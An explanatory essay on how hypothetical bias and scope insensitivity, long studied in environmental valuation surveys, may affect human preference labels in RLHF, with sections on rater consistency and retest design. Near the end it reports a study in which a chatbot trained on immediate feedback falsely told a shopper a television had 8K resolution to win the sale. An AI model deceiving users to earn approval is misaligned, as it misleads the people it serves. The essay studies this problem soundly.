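# Hypothetical bias and scope insensitivity in the human feedback used to train AI

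## How environmental surveys and AI training each turn answers into values

Hypothetical bias and scope insensitivity are two faults in the answers people give when asked what something is worth. Hypothetical bias is the difference between the value a person states when the answer has no consequences and the value they show when the consequences are real. For example, a man tells an interviewer that he would pay $50 toward a cleaner river, but pays only $20 when asked for the money. Scope insensitivity means that a stated value changes too little when the quantity changes, as when a woman offers $40 to clean up one lake and $42 to clean up ten. Environmental economists have studied both for decades because they use surveys to value things that nobody sells.

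AI developers collect similar answers. They pay people, called raters, to judge which of a model's responses is better or how harmful a response is, and they train the model on these recorded judgments, called preference labels. Hypothetical bias could appear in labels if a rater prefers the response that recommends seeing a doctor, though he would follow the other response if he had the same complaint himself. Scope insensitivity could appear if he gives a harm score of 80 out of 100 to a response that could injure one person and 82 to a response that could injure a thousand. How far the economists' findings apply to real labels depends on how similar the two procedures are.

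### Contingent valuation

Economists usually infer values from purchases, but some goods are never bought. Carson (2012), in *Contingent Valuation*, describes a person who would give something up to keep a wilderness intact but never plans to go there. Economists call this passive use value. A single-issue referendum would reveal it, but the United States holds no such votes nationally and few at the state level. A cost-benefit analysis that omits passive use value in effect sets it at zero, though the sums can be large. After the tanker Exxon Valdez spilled oil off Alaska in 1989, one study put the loss from missed recreation days in Prince William Sound at $4 million. Carson and his colleagues, working for the state of Alaska, estimated that Americans would pay about $3 billion to avoid a similar spill.

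Their method was contingent valuation, in which researchers describe a good and ask people what they would pay for it. Researchers use the answers to estimate willingness to pay, the most money a person would give up to get the good. Contingent valuation is one of several stated preference methods, which infer values from answers to questions instead of from choices with real consequences. Carson is a leading practitioner and defender of the method. Exxon-sponsored researchers concluded that it was unreliable, a government panel later gave it cautious support, and economists still argue about it.

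Designers of a contingent valuation survey first define the change that people will be asked to value. MARBEFES (2026), a European research project on marine biodiversity, tells them to identify how much of the good there is now and how much there would be after the change, and then to decide whose values to measure. They next choose a means of payment. Carson recommends a compulsory one, typically a tax or a utility bill, so that respondents expect to pay if the change goes ahead.

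The interviewer then asks either an open question, for the most the respondent would pay, or a yes/no question, which names a cost and asks for a vote. Johnston, Boyle and colleagues (2017), in *Contemporary Guidance for Stated Preference Studies*, object to the classic open question because it is not incentive compatible, meaning that telling the truth is not always the respondent's best strategy. Someone who badly wants the river cleaned, and doubts she will be billed for the figure she names, has an incentive to name a huge one. A single yes/no vote on a compulsory payment removes that incentive, provided she believes that her answer may influence the decision and that she will have to pay if the plan passes. Economists call this belief consequentiality. Creating it and explaining the proposed change both take work. The Exxon Valdez questionnaire ran to 39 pages, not counting the maps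 and photographs.

A later survey, on the 2010 BP oil spill in the Gulf of Mexico, is a good example of how votes become a dollar figure. In *Economists Price BP Oil Spill Damage to Natural Resources at $17.2 Billion*, Kiderra (2017) reports that interviewers met 3,656 randomly selected adults face to face. They described the Gulf before the spill, the injuries to it, a program that would prevent a similar accident, and a one-time tax the respondent's household would owe. Each respondent then voted for or against the program.

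Each respondent voted on one of five tax amounts, drawn at random. A yes at $65 shows only that the household would pay at least $65, and a no shows only that it would pay less, so the average value has to be estimated from all the votes. Among respondents who heard the longer of two lists of injuries, 57.7% voted yes at $15, 48.8% at $65, 38.0% at $135, 34.6% at $265 and 28.1% at $435. A cautious estimate counts each household as paying no more than the highest of the five taxes it would accept. The average is then 57.7% of the first $15, plus 48.8% of the next $50, 38.0% of the next $70, 34.6% of the next $130 and 28.1% of the last $170. This comes to about $152, within a dollar of the published $153. Multiplying $153 by roughly 113 million households gives $17.2 billion.

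### Reinforcement learning from human feedback

A language model that has only learned to predict the next word is more likely to continue a text than to answer a question. In an example from Lambert (2025), *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, such a model is given the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was". The model names George W. Bush, then continues with executive orders, gambling law and plant breeders' rights. Developers have several ways to make such a model useful, and the one that depends on preference labels is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). They use the labels to train a second model, the reward model, which gives any response a numerical score. They then train the language model to produce responses that score higher.

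In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) at OpenAI set out the procedure that later developers adapted. They hired 40 contractors as raters. The raters first wrote examples of good responses for the model to imitate. They then ranked several of the model's responses to the same prompt, and the team trained a reward model on rankings for about 33,000 prompts. Finally, the team adjusted the language model by reinforcement learning, using the reward model's score as the reward.

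Rawat (2026) writes in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* that raters compare responses because people cannot assign a meaningful number to a paragraph but can reliably say which of two is better. Some developers also ask how much better. Anthropic's early interface had an eight-point scale from a strong preference for one response to a strong preference for the other. According to Lambert, the reward model was still trained only on which side of the scale the rater chose, so slight and strong preferences had the same effect.

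To get from choices to scores, developers usually rely on the Bradley-Terry model, the assumption that the chance of choosing one response over another depends on the difference between their scores. Write r_A and r_B for the scores of responses A and B. Then

P(A chosen over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B))).

Suppose A scores 2 and B scores 1. The difference is 1, exp(−1) is about 0.37, and the probability that a rater picks A is 1/(1 + 0.37), or about 73%. Scores of 12 and 11 give the same probability, because it depends only on the difference between the scores. Equal scores give 50%, and a difference of 3 gives about 95%.

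Training uses the same formula to estimate unknown scores from known choices. The developer starts with a reward model whose scores are poor and penalizes it for each label by the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the rater's choice. If the model scores A at 2 and B at 1, the penalty is 0.31 if the rater picked A and 1.31 if the rater picked B. The developer then adjusts the reward model to reduce the average penalty, which makes its scores fit the labels better. In the last stage, the language model writes responses, the reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning makes high-scoring responses more likely. A further penalty keeps the language model close to its starting point, since the scores are unreliable for text unlike anything the raters saw. Direct preference optimization, a popular shortcut, uses the same formula to train the language model directly on the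 labels, without a separate reward model.

RLHF is now one of several training stages, and AI models supply many of the labels that people once supplied. Lambert reports that academic studies find AI preference labels are about as good as human ones, yet the leading laboratories still treat human labels as a competitive advantage. The laboratories do not disclose their mix of human and AI labels.

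Rawat points out that the formula is economists' binary logit, a standard model of choice between two options. Johnston and colleagues trace the framework of stated preference research back to the psychologist Louis Thurstone's 1927 work on comparisons. A survey researcher can fit the same curve to votes on a tax by letting the score difference be a − b·t, where t is the tax in dollars. Half the respondents then vote yes when t equals a/b. With a = 1.3 and b = 0.01, that tax is $130.

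An ordinary preference label can't be converted this way because it contains no t. A score difference of 1 means that raters pick A 73% of the time, and it has no unit in money or in harm. Whitfill and Slocum (2025) illustrate the problem in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*. Nearly every rater will prefer a response without an obvious spelling error to the same response with one, and accurate health information to dangerously wrong advice. Because the choice frequencies are the same, the formula makes the two improvements equally large. The form of the label causes this loss of magnitude, which would occur even if every rater knew exactly how much worse the medical error was. Any search for scope insensitivity in labels therefore has to distinguish this effect from insensitivity in the raters themselves.

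### How far the analogy goes

The most obvious similarity is that survey respondents and AI raters both have little at stake in their answers. Johnston and colleagues quote an economist's quip from 1965: "Ask a hypothetical question and you will get a hypothetical response." Carson replies that a good survey is not hypothetical in this sense, because respondents believe that the government may act on the results and tax them for it. Raters meet at most half of that standard. Each label does affect the model slightly, but a rater who picks the worse response loses nothing by it and may never use the model.

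Environmental surveys and AI training also often ask people to judge unfamiliar things. Few people have ever had to put a price on a marsh or decide which of two replies about abortion is more neutral. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (2025) cites psychological research in which people form a preference while stating it. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, apply this point to raters, but they expect most raters to hold a real preference when one response is clearly better. The similarity to environmental surveys is therefore strongest for contested and value-laden judgments, and weak for a choice between a working answer and a broken one.

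Answers in both settings are also one-off. A shopper who overpays for bad coffee learns from it and buys another kind next week, but a survey respondent votes once and never sees the program. Raters may get some practice by judging hundreds of pairs, but Whitfill and Slocum note that datasets typically hold a single comparison for any given pair, and raters do not find out what came of their choices. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) explains that the usual defense, that errors average out over many labels, assumes disagreement among raters is noise around one stable preference. Averaging removes such noise but not errors that most raters make in the same direction, as hypothetical bias and scope insensitivity would be.

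Raters are paid workers with detailed written instructions, whereas a survey researcher wants respondents' own values. A rater who sets aside her own taste to follow the instructions is doing the job properly, so a gap between her labels and her private choices need not be a fault. Lambert lists as an open question whether professional raters follow the instructions or their own values. Pay also gives raters a different kind of stake in their answers, because if a supervisor checks their work, it is safer to give the label the supervisor expects.

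Raters also judge on behalf of others. Most of the prompts in the study by Ouyang and colleagues came from OpenAI's customers, but Ouyang and colleagues say that their model follows the "stated preferences" of a specific group, mostly their raters and researchers. This makes hypothetical bias harder to define. For the cleaner river, the real value is what the same household pays when the bill arrives. For a label, the real value might be what the rater would choose for herself, what the customer would choose, or how well the customer fares after following the advice, and these can differ. An auditor has to choose one of them before measuring how far the labels depart from it.

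Survey respondents weigh a good against money, while raters usually compare two texts. If raters overvalue every response by the same amount, the excess cancels in the score difference r_A − r_B and does not affect the model. Uneven overvaluation remains in the difference, so if raters praise cautious responses more than they would value them in use, the scores of those responses will rise relative to the rest.

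Finally, raters don't usually name a price. Whitfill and Slocum are an exception: they asked five raters how much they would pay for the better response in more than 25,000 pairs. They collected no money, though they say one could in an ideal setting. These answers are much closer to contingent valuation than ordinary labels are. They show how strongly raters prefer a response, which ordinary labels don't, but economists have long doubted that people would actually pay the amounts they state in hypothetical questions.

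For anyone who collects or audits preference labels, this raises the questions of whether the labels show hypothetical bias and scope insensitivity, and which of the economists' remedies still work on paid raters who compare texts for other people. Both questions make sense only if the rater has a judgment that the label could misstate, and on contested prompts the rater may not have one.

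## Checking that raters hold a stable judgment

Suppose a rater scores a reply about abortion at 30 on Monday and the same reply at 80 on Thursday. An auditor can't tell how far either score is from her real value, or whether she has one. He also can't test her for scope insensitivity, because swings of 50 points on the same reply would hide any response to the size of a harm. An audit should therefore begin by asking raters some questions twice.

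Political scientists ran into this problem in the 1960s. As Ghafouri and colleagues recount, Philip Converse compared people's answers to the same political questions months apart and found that many were essentially random. People with no opinion often answer anyway, to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant. Researchers call such answers non-attitudes.

In 1995 the psychologist Paul Slovic described a milder problem, which is that people often form a preference only while stating it. They use whatever considerations the question brings to mind, so they may choose A over B but give B the higher score when they rate each on a scale. Such a constructed preference still carries some information about the rater's values, while a non-attitude carries none. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that if a rater would choose response A in 75% of contexts, a developer can reasonably train on this weak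 preference.

### Inconsistent scores in two datasets

Ghafouri and colleagues looked for both problems in two public datasets. Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues built the first, PRISM, by having 1,500 people from 75 countries talk to language models and score the responses on a slider from 1 to 100 (*The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, 2024). In the second, PluriHarms, 100 raters scored prompts for harm from 0 to 100.

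Neither dataset includes a planned retest, so the team searched for pairs of similar prompts that the same rater had scored. They measured similarity with software, on a scale where 1 means identical, and required at least 0.9 in PRISM and 0.7 in PluriHarms, where no rater saw the same prompt twice. They called a pair inconsistent if the rater's two scores differed by 15 points or more, which was true of 136 of 683 PRISM pairs (19.9%) and 240 of 673 PluriHarms pairs (35.7%).

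Both percentages overstate the problem. Only 65 of the 136 PRISM pairs contain the same response twice. In the other 71, the rater scored two different responses and may have had good reason to prefer one. The 673 PluriHarms pairs come from seven pairs of prompts, and in four of the seven the researchers considered one prompt more harmful. In about 106 of the 240 "inconsistencies", the rater scored that prompt more than 15 points higher, as the researchers thought a rater should.

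The team then examined the 44 PRISM cases in which the prompt, response and model were identical, and found that the scores differed by 35 points on average. They classified 25 cases as non-attitudes, including one in which a rater scored the same friendly reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100. They classified 14 as constructed preferences. In one of these, a rater scored a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model at 87 and 54, perhaps because it seemed balanced the first time and evasive the second. Four more looked like mistakes, such as a score of 47 for a response that only repeated the prompt, and one looked like a real but unsettled opinion.

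These labels are the researchers' interpretations. They called a case a non-attitude largely when they could not imagine anyone having a preference about the content, so they predictably gave that label to all 18 cases with greetings and similar small talk. Only four of the 44 cases involved contested values, where non-attitudes would matter most, and the researchers labeled none of those four a non-attitude.

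The 44 cases are also weak evidence of how common instability is, because the team selected them for large differences. In a similar check without that selection, Kirk and colleagues found that when one person scored identical responses to the same prompt, the scores differed by a median of 1 point and a mean of 5.8. Most of those people saw the identical responses side by side, and the same is probably true of many of the 44. After the opening message, PRISM raters always scored two responses from one model together, and sometimes the two were identical. A large gap between their scores may then be a slip of the hand. Four of the published examples include a score of exactly 50, which could mean that the rater never moved the slider.

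PluriHarms provides better evidence on this point because it tests whether wording changes the score. On the three pairs of prompts that the researchers considered equivalent, 71% of score pairs differed by 15 points or less, and 17% differed by more than 30. One rater gave 100 and 0 to two requests for help with the same act of industrial sabotage. On the four pairs of prompts with a real difference, the milder prompt scored more than 15 points above the worse one in 8% of score pairs.

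However, a single researcher decided which prompts were equivalent. On average, raters scored one version of the sabotage request 15 points higher than the other, so they may have seen a difference that the researcher did not. That pair and one about software security account for 42 of the 47 gaps above 30 points.

Ghafouri and colleagues' data can't show whether raters answered inconsistently because they had no opinion or because their attention lapsed. They argue against carelessness on the grounds that inconsistencies persist among raters who pass attention checks, and vary with wording and content. But a rater can pass every check and still misread one prompt, and a single lapse is enough to make a pair of answers inconsistent.

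Their most cited result is about harm verdicts. They sorted the PluriHarms prompts into themes such as privacy, then compared how much each rater's scores varied within a theme with how much random sets of that rater's scores varied. Raters whose relative variation was below the median gave harm scores that averaged 13 points higher than the other raters' scores. The researchers then simulated majority verdicts by panels of five, and report that removing the inconsistent raters reversed 18.6% of the verdicts.

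The 18.6% figure is probably too high. According to the paper's appendix, the verdicts on 17 of PluriHarms's 150 prompts flip when all five panelists come from the consistent half of raters, and 11 flip when all come from the inconsistent half. Filtering out inconsistent raters therefore flips about 11% of verdicts, and reaching about 18.6% requires adding the two counts.

The measure of inconsistency is a bigger problem for studying scope insensitivity. A rater who gives 85 to every prompt about self-harm counts as very consistent, while one who gives 20 to a mild prompt and 95 to a severe one counts as less consistent, even though she is responding to the size of the harm. An auditor who filters raters by this measure could remove those most sensitive to that difference.

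### Swapped choices

Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, tested raters with a trick that psychologists call choice blindness. Fifty online workers each compared 20 pairs of AI responses. After half of the comparisons, workers saw a new page showing the response they had chosen, with a question about why it was better. For each worker, four of these pages instead showed the rejected response, under a heading that said the worker had selected it. Workers objected to only 18 of the 200 swaps (9%).

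A worker who misses a swap may still have had a preference. She saw one response by itself, with no label and no way to look back, so she could have forgotten the wording of a response she had good reason to choose. Many choices were also probably close, since the workers agreed with the dataset's existing labels only 56% of the time. Some workers noticed the swap without objecting during the task, since nine of them described it afterward.

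The written reasons are more informative. In 34.5% of the swaps, the worker did not object but gave reasons that fit the response she had originally chosen, so she retained part of her first judgment. In another 21%, her reasons fit the swapped text, so she was praising a response she had just rejected. Most of the remaining reasons were too vague to match to either response. The 21% is the best evidence that workers made up reasons on the spot, and it suggests that an auditor should not treat a written justification as proof of a real preference. It doesn't show that the original choices were arbitrary, because Wu would have had to ask the workers to choose again to find that out.

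Wu also told fifteen AI judges, all models from 2024 and 2025, that they had preferred the response they had rejected. Nine accepted this in at most 1.5% of trials, and the other six in 4% to 33%. They could check the claim by rereading their earlier answers, which were still in the conversation. When those answers gave a choice without reasons, four judges accepted the false claim much more often, and DeepSeek-R1's rate rose from 1.5% to 52%. When told that the other response was much better and that it should reconsider, the median judge changed its choice 91% of the time. A developer who uses AI judges should therefore keep any hint of the preferred answer out of the prompt, but these results are little evidence of how stable the judges' choices are without such hints.

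### Asking the same question again

The most direct retest of preference labels, reported in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), involved only ten people. They compared answers to questions from their own ChatGPT histories and judged the same pairs again three days later. They preferred the same response in 51 of 75 comparisons, or 68%. Agreement was 74% when they had first called a response "much better" and 59% when they had called it "slightly better". The researchers therefore used only the "much better" labels to train and test their reward model.

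Two answers to the same pair can agree 68% of the time for two very different reasons. Raters might have a weak preference on every pair. If a rater picks her favorite with probability p each time, two answers agree with probability p² + (1 − p)², which at p = 0.8 is 0.64 + 0.04 = 0.68. Raters might instead have a firm preference on 36% of pairs and toss a coin on the rest, which gives 0.36 + 0.32 = 0.68. The second case consists mostly of non-attitudes, and telling it apart from the first takes more than two answers per pair. With ten answers, the chance that all agree is 11% in the first case and 36% in the second.

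In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues asked people which of two hypothetical patients should get the only available kidney. They analyzed responses from 404 participants who completed three to five sessions and passed the attention checks. Each session had 60 comparisons. The same six appeared twice in every session, with the order changed, so each participant judged each one six to ten times.

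On average, participants departed from their own usual answer 6% to 20% of the time, depending on the comparison. The rate was lowest when nearly every feature favored one patient and higher when participants had to weigh advantages on both sides. Someone who answered six times by tossing a coin would depart from their more common answer about 34% of the time, so the average participant was not guessing even on the hard cases. Participants who took longer were also slightly less stable, which is hard to explain by carelessness.

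The average hides large differences between people. In an earlier kidney study, *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (2024), participants agreed almost unanimously on the uncontroversial repeated questions, but on the controversial ones individual stability ranged from 50%, no better than chance, to 100%. The same question can therefore elicit a firm view from one rater and a non-attitude from another.

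Models trained on less stable answers are less accurate. Keswani and colleagues trained a model on each participant's choices, and its error rate was 16 percentage points higher for the least stable group than for the most stable. They caution that some changes may be legitimate. Some participants relied on fewer features as the sessions went on, either because they were tired or because they had worked out what mattered to them, and it's impossible to tell which from the choices alone. The participants were also laypeople deciding about imaginary patients over a couple of weeks at most.

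Some inconsistency is normal in any survey. *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (2024) includes a two-week retest of 200 people, who gave the same answer to 80% of items from the General Social Survey, a long-running American opinion poll, and to 58% of items on a personality test. Yet their overall personality scores from the two sessions correlated at 0.88, because each score combines several answers, which reduces the effect of inconsistency in any one of them. A rater's general leanings may likewise be stable even if her individual labels are not.

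In *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) brought back 530 PRISM participants after two years and showed them what they had written about how AI should behave. Ninety-two percent said it still reflected their preferences, although it is easy to agree with one's own words. When the same people both rated and ranked four models in one sitting, their ratings and rankings put the same model first only 69% of the time.

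### A retest procedure

Most of the repeated items should be contested ones, like those the auditor later wants to test for bias. The rest should be pairs in which one response is plainly better, because these reveal carelessness. Greetings and small talk are not worth repeating. If raters repeat their answers on the plain pairs but not on the contested ones, they probably have weak opinions on the contested ones, or none.

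Ghafouri and colleagues recommend repeating 5% to 8% of each rater's items, with a minimum of 15 to 20 repeats per rater. In their example, repeating 5% adds $250 to a labeling budget of $5,000. Twenty repeats reveal only very unreliable raters, since an agreement rate of 80% would have a margin of error of about 18 points. Pooling 400 repeats from 20 raters reduces the margin to about 4 points, so the auditor should base the main decision on pooled results for each type of item. Asking about a few contested items six to ten times, as in the kidney study, can also help separate weak preferences from guesses.

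The repeats should come in a different session, at least a few days later. Ghafouri and colleagues allow repeats within a session after 20 other items, but raters may then remember their answers. Waiting much longer than two weeks gives people time to change their minds for good reasons. Swapping the positions of the two responses makes a repeat harder to recognize and reveals raters who always pick the same side. *How Consistent Are Humans When Grading Programming Assignments?* (2024) told its graders that the collection might contain duplicates, so that they would not look up and copy their earlier grade when an item seemed familiar.

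For scores, the auditor has to decide in advance how close two answers must be to count as consistent, and a generous tolerance makes the test too easy. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), raters judged the similarity of two responses on a five-point scale, and every repeated rating was within one point of the original. But ratings by two different people were also within one point of each other about 80% of the time.

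Agreement has no established pass mark, but existing results suggest a rough one. On the easiest kidney comparison, participants gave their usual answer about 94% of the time, which implies that two answers agree about 89% of the time. Agreement far below that on plain cases points to careless raters or confusing instructions, which the auditor should fix first. On contested two-way choices, the work should stop if agreement is no better than chance (about 60% or less with 100 repeats), because measuring bias in such labels would be pointless. The auditor can then rewrite the question, let raters answer that they can't judge, or leave those items out.

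Raters who pass a consistency check may still be biased. Someone who always takes "helpful" to mean "informative" will repeat her answers, and so will someone who gives every serious harm a 90. AI judges pass especially easily. In the two-week study, AI simulations of the participants gave the same answer to 96% of the opinion items when the researchers ran them twice.

The retest rate is also a baseline for measuring hypothetical bias. If raters reverse 32% of their own choices after three days, instability alone would be enough to produce a 32% mismatch between their labels and their later real choices.

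## Measuring the gap between stated and real value

An auditor checking whether a rater's label overstates the value of a reply has to compare the label with a benchmark, and the result depends on which benchmark the auditor picks. Suppose a rater prefers the reply that tells a man with mild chest pain to see a doctor today. The man may turn out to have a pulled muscle and a $200 bill, and the rater might have stayed at home with the same pain. A panel of doctors might still endorse the reply after discussing both facts. Her label looks wrong when judged by the man's outcome or by what she would have done herself, but right when judged by the panel's verdict.

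### Choosing a benchmark

Economists measure the gap against real payments, which suits surveys that ask people what they would pay. Even there, the method assumes that cash payments are unbiased measures of true value, as Murphy, Allen and colleagues openly do in *A Meta-Analysis of Hypothetical Bias in Stated Preference Valuation*. But a household that gives nothing toward a cleaner river may be relying on its neighbors to pay, in which case its donation understates what the river is worth to it. In Ohio State University's *Study suggests people overestimate what they’re willing to pay when answering surveys*, the economist Wuyang Hu says he is also cautious about "real" spending, since it usually happens in an experiment and participants may know that researchers are watching.

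Haghani, Bliemer and colleagues distinguish five levels of realism in *Hypothetical bias in stated choice experiments*, using drivers' choice of route as an example. In increasing order of realism, researchers can ask about routes in an online survey, charge real tolls in a driving simulator, send participants on set trips in their own cars, track the trips they make anyway, or analyze phone data from drivers who don't know they are being studied. In the studies they reviewed, 39 comparisons used the second level as the benchmark and only seven used the fifth. They therefore define hypothetical bias as any deviation from a more realistic setting, in either direction. People usually overstate what they would pay for a good, but travel researchers often find that drivers understate what saving time is worth to them.

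For a preference label, the closest equivalent to real payment is a choice in which the rater has something at stake. If two replies recommend different laptops, for example, an auditor can promise to give the rater the laptop recommended by the reply she prefers. This shows only whether she would act on her label when choosing for herself, given what she believes at the time.

What happens after a user acts on a reply can reveal mistakes that the rater could not have seen. Measuring these outcomes works well when people agree on what counts as success and can observe it soon, as with code that has to run. Outcomes are a poor measure when luck matters or the user ignores the advice, because a bad result can follow good advice. They also can't show which of two replies about abortion was more neutral.

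For such questions, the remaining candidate for a benchmark is considered judgment, meaning what raters conclude after they have had time, evidence and a chance to hear objections. Here stated values may even be a better guide than real choices, the reverse of the economists' ranking. Suppose a man labels "return the wallet" as the better advice and then keeps a wallet he finds. If behavior is the benchmark, his label is biased. But he judged more fairly when he wrote the label, because he had nothing to gain. He may regard keeping the wallet as a lapse, and few people would want an assistant trained on his lapses.

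Having nothing to lose can also distort a moral judgment. The same man might want an assistant to refuse every question about drug doses because he doesn't need the answers, as a nurse would. To test whether he holds a principle or is just indifferent, the auditor can show him what she loses when the assistant refuses, then ask again. If he keeps his answer, the auditor has a better reason to accept it as the benchmark, though it's still a stated answer, and a whole panel can share a prejudice.

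An auditor will probably need more than one benchmark. Outcomes suit practical advice, people's own choices with real stakes suit matters of taste, and considered judgments suit moral questions. A single "bias rate" for a dataset that mixes all three would mean very little.

### The economists' experiment

To measure hypothetical bias, researchers randomly assign people to answer a question with or without real consequences. Suppose researchers offer 200 people a water filter. Half of them state the most they would pay, and their average is $30. The other half pay with their own money and take the filter home, and their average is $20. The ratio of the means is 30/20 = 1.5, so people overstated the filter's value by 50%. Random assignment makes it unlikely that the gap arose because the first group contained more people who wanted a filter.

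Both groups must answer in the same format. Murphy and colleagues show what can happen when they don't, in a criticism of a 2001 meta-analysis (a statistical summary of earlier studies) by John List and Craig Gallet. The meta-analysis included eight comparisons of the payment people would accept to give something up. Two came from a study that asked an open question in the hypothetical condition and ran an auction in the real one, and their ratios of stated to real value were at least 17 times the mean of the others. A later review, *The Extent of Hypothetical Bias in Willingness to Accept*, covers 86 such comparisons from 21 studies and finds little or no bias in most of them. Here too, one study seems to have created the impression that the bias was extreme.

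An auditor can save money by having the same raters answer twice, first without stakes and then with them, but this may understate the gap. Murphy and colleagues found smaller gaps in studies that did this, possibly because participants wanted their payments to match their earlier answers. The auditor would also have to subtract the reversals that occur in any retest. With separate groups, he compares the overall share choosing each response, so individual answers don't need to match.

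Suppose 200 raters label a pair of laptop recommendations in the ordinary way and 60% prefer response A. Another 200 know they will receive the laptop their preferred response recommends, and 45% prefer A. The gap is 15 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 10. Detecting even a fairly large bias on a single pair therefore takes hundreds of raters, so an audit would normally pool many pairs of the same type.

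The auditor should report the 15-point gap rather than the ratio of 60 to 45, because the ratio of shares doesn't measure the ratio of values. In the filter example, suppose half of the survey respondents would say yes at $30, while half of the real buyers would pay $20. Suppose also that the Bradley-Terry curve describes both groups and that each extra $10 lowers the score by 1. At $20, 73% say yes in the survey and 50% buy, a ratio of about 1.5. At $40, the shares are 27% and 12%, a ratio of about 2.3, even though the bias is $10 at both prices.

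Real stakes can also change how carefully people answer. *Identifying the Impact of Hypothetical Stakes on Experimental Outcomes and Treatment Effects* (Fitzgerald, 2024) describes a review of 31 studies in which answers almost always fell closer to the theoretical prediction when stakes were real, although such studies rarely report how precisely they measured the change. Less noisy answers produce larger score differences in a reward model. If raters choose the better response in every pair 73% of the time without stakes and 88% of the time with them, the fitted score difference doubles from 1 to 2, even though the relative quality of the responses has not changed.

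Haghani and colleagues suggest avoiding this problem by comparing how people trade one feature against another. If a useful warning raises the score twice as much as a shorter answer does, both with and without stakes, then stakes have only made the raters more consistent. If the warning counts twice as much without stakes but the two features count equally with stakes, the ordinary labels overvalue warnings relative to shorter answers.

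### How large the gap is in surveys

List and Gallet pooled 58 comparisons from 29 studies and found that people overstated values by a factor of about three on average. Murphy and colleagues applied stricter rules, including requiring a common format, and kept 83 comparisons from 28 studies. Their mean ratio of stated to real value was 2.60, but the median was 1.35. Atozou, Tamini and colleagues (2020), in *Factors Explaining Hypothetical Bias*, collected 462 comparisons from 87 studies and found a mean of 2.11 and a median of 1.41. In the 291 comparisons where researchers did nothing to reduce the bias, the mean was 2.52 and the median 1.58.

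Penn and Hu (2018) analyzed 131 studies in *Understanding hypothetical bias*. According to Ohio State University, people in those studies said they would spend about twice what they actually spent. For ordinary consumer products, Schmidt and Bijmolt (2019) combined 115 estimates from 77 studies and found a much lower average overstatement of 21%. The later meta-analyses of environmental and other goods reuse many of the same experiments, so these results are not independent.

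The mean is far above the median because a few ratios are very large. In Murphy and colleagues' data, the ten largest average 10.3 and the other 73 average 1.54. Half of the ratios lie between 0.85 and 1.50, while the highest is 25. Averaging ratios also gives overstatement more weight than understatement. If people state double what they pay in one study and half what they pay in another, the errors are opposite and equal in proportion, but the ratios, 2 and 0.5, average 1.25 rather than 1.

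The median is therefore the better guide to a typical study, and a claim that people overstate values "by a factor of two or three" exaggerates what usually happens. Still, an auditor can't dismiss the large ratios, because Murphy and colleagues found no systematic pattern among the most biased comparisons, so nobody can rule out in advance that a new survey will be as biased.

The best predictor of the gap was the size of the stated value. In Murphy and colleagues' simplest model, the expected ratio of stated to real value is 1.84 for a stated value of about $7 and 2.59 for one of about $27. They write that the expected ratio is close to 1 at $10, but their published equation gives about 2, so their suggestion that small amounts are free of the bias is doubtful. Part of the relationship may also be an artifact, because when a study's average stated value is high by chance, its ratio is too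 high as well.

In the same data, questions that ask people to choose rather than name an amount were associated with smaller gaps. This is mildly encouraging for preference labels, which are choices. The effects of other factors are less certain. Murphy and colleagues found larger gaps among students, but almost all the student studies took place in groups, so they couldn't separate the effect of being a student from that of being in a group. Penn and Hu found students no less reliable than anyone else. Earlier meta-analyses disagree about whether the gap is larger for public goods, such as a clean river, or for private ones. In Atozou and colleagues' data, the medians are nearly identical, at 1.39 for public goods and 1.41 for private ones.

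None of these ratios can be used to correct labels. Dividing a harm score of 80 by 1.41 would be meaningless, because harm scores and real payments have no common unit. Economists' experiments are more useful to an auditor as a design to copy than as a source of numbers.

### When the average gap is zero

Fitzgerald explains why a developer should still run such experiments for a task on which earlier researchers found no difference between real and hypothetical answers. Most tests compare the average answer with and without stakes, which is enough if the researcher wants only that average. To learn how much a product feature changes the answer, she has to check whether stakes alter the feature's effect, which the overall average doesn't show.

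Preference labels record differences in value between responses, so they can be wrong even when hypothetical stakes don't change the average value. Imagine that raters without stakes value a cautious response at 8 and a direct one at 4, while raters who must follow the advice value them at 5 and 7. The average is 6 in both groups, so a traditional test that compares averages would find no hypothetical bias, even though the preferred response has changed from the cautious one to the direct one. Fitzgerald reanalyzed three experiments that varied both the stakes and some other treatment, and he found that the bias in average outcomes and the bias in the treatment's effect sometimes had opposite signs.

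In 2002 Charles Holt and Susan Laury published a list of paired lotteries that is now a standard test of risk attitudes. Each row offers a safer lottery, with two similar prizes, and a riskier one, with one large and one small prize. The chance of the better prize rises from row to row, and cautious people wait longer before switching to the riskier lottery. People became much more cautious when Holt and Laury multiplied all the prizes and paid them, but their choices hardly changed when the multiplied prizes were hypothetical.

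A later experiment, which Fitzgerald cites, found that people made about the same number of safe choices on this list whether the stakes were real or hypothetical. The two results are compatible, because real and hypothetical choices can match at one level of stakes and still change differently as the stakes grow. Agreement on small bets is therefore only weak evidence that raters judging advice about large losses or serious injuries would answer the same way if the stakes were real.

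### Satisfaction and benefit in a simulated shop

Experiments with real payments compare what people say with what they do. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained chatbots to help customers choose among three products, and compared what customers said about a chatbot with how well they fared after taking its advice. The chatbot could see each product's price and eight features, but the customer had to ask about the features. Each customer had one firm requirement, such as a television with 8K resolution, and often preferred to pay less.

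The researchers scored the result for the customer, which they called true utility, as follows:

- U = 0 if the customer buys nothing
- U = −1 if the product lacks the required feature
- U = (lowest price of any product with the feature) / (price paid) if the product has the feature

In one example, televisions A and C both have 8K resolution, and A costs $1,860 while C costs $1,438. Television B costs $1,010, but its listing doesn't mention resolution. A customer gets a utility of 1 from buying C and 1,438/1,860, or 0.77, from buying A. A chatbot trained on immediate feedback told the customer that B had 8K resolution and was the cheapest option, and the customer chose B.

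The researchers chose to score a wrong purchase as −1. With a smaller penalty, some negative averages would have been positive, so comparing chatbots' scores is more informative than looking at whether a score is above or below zero.

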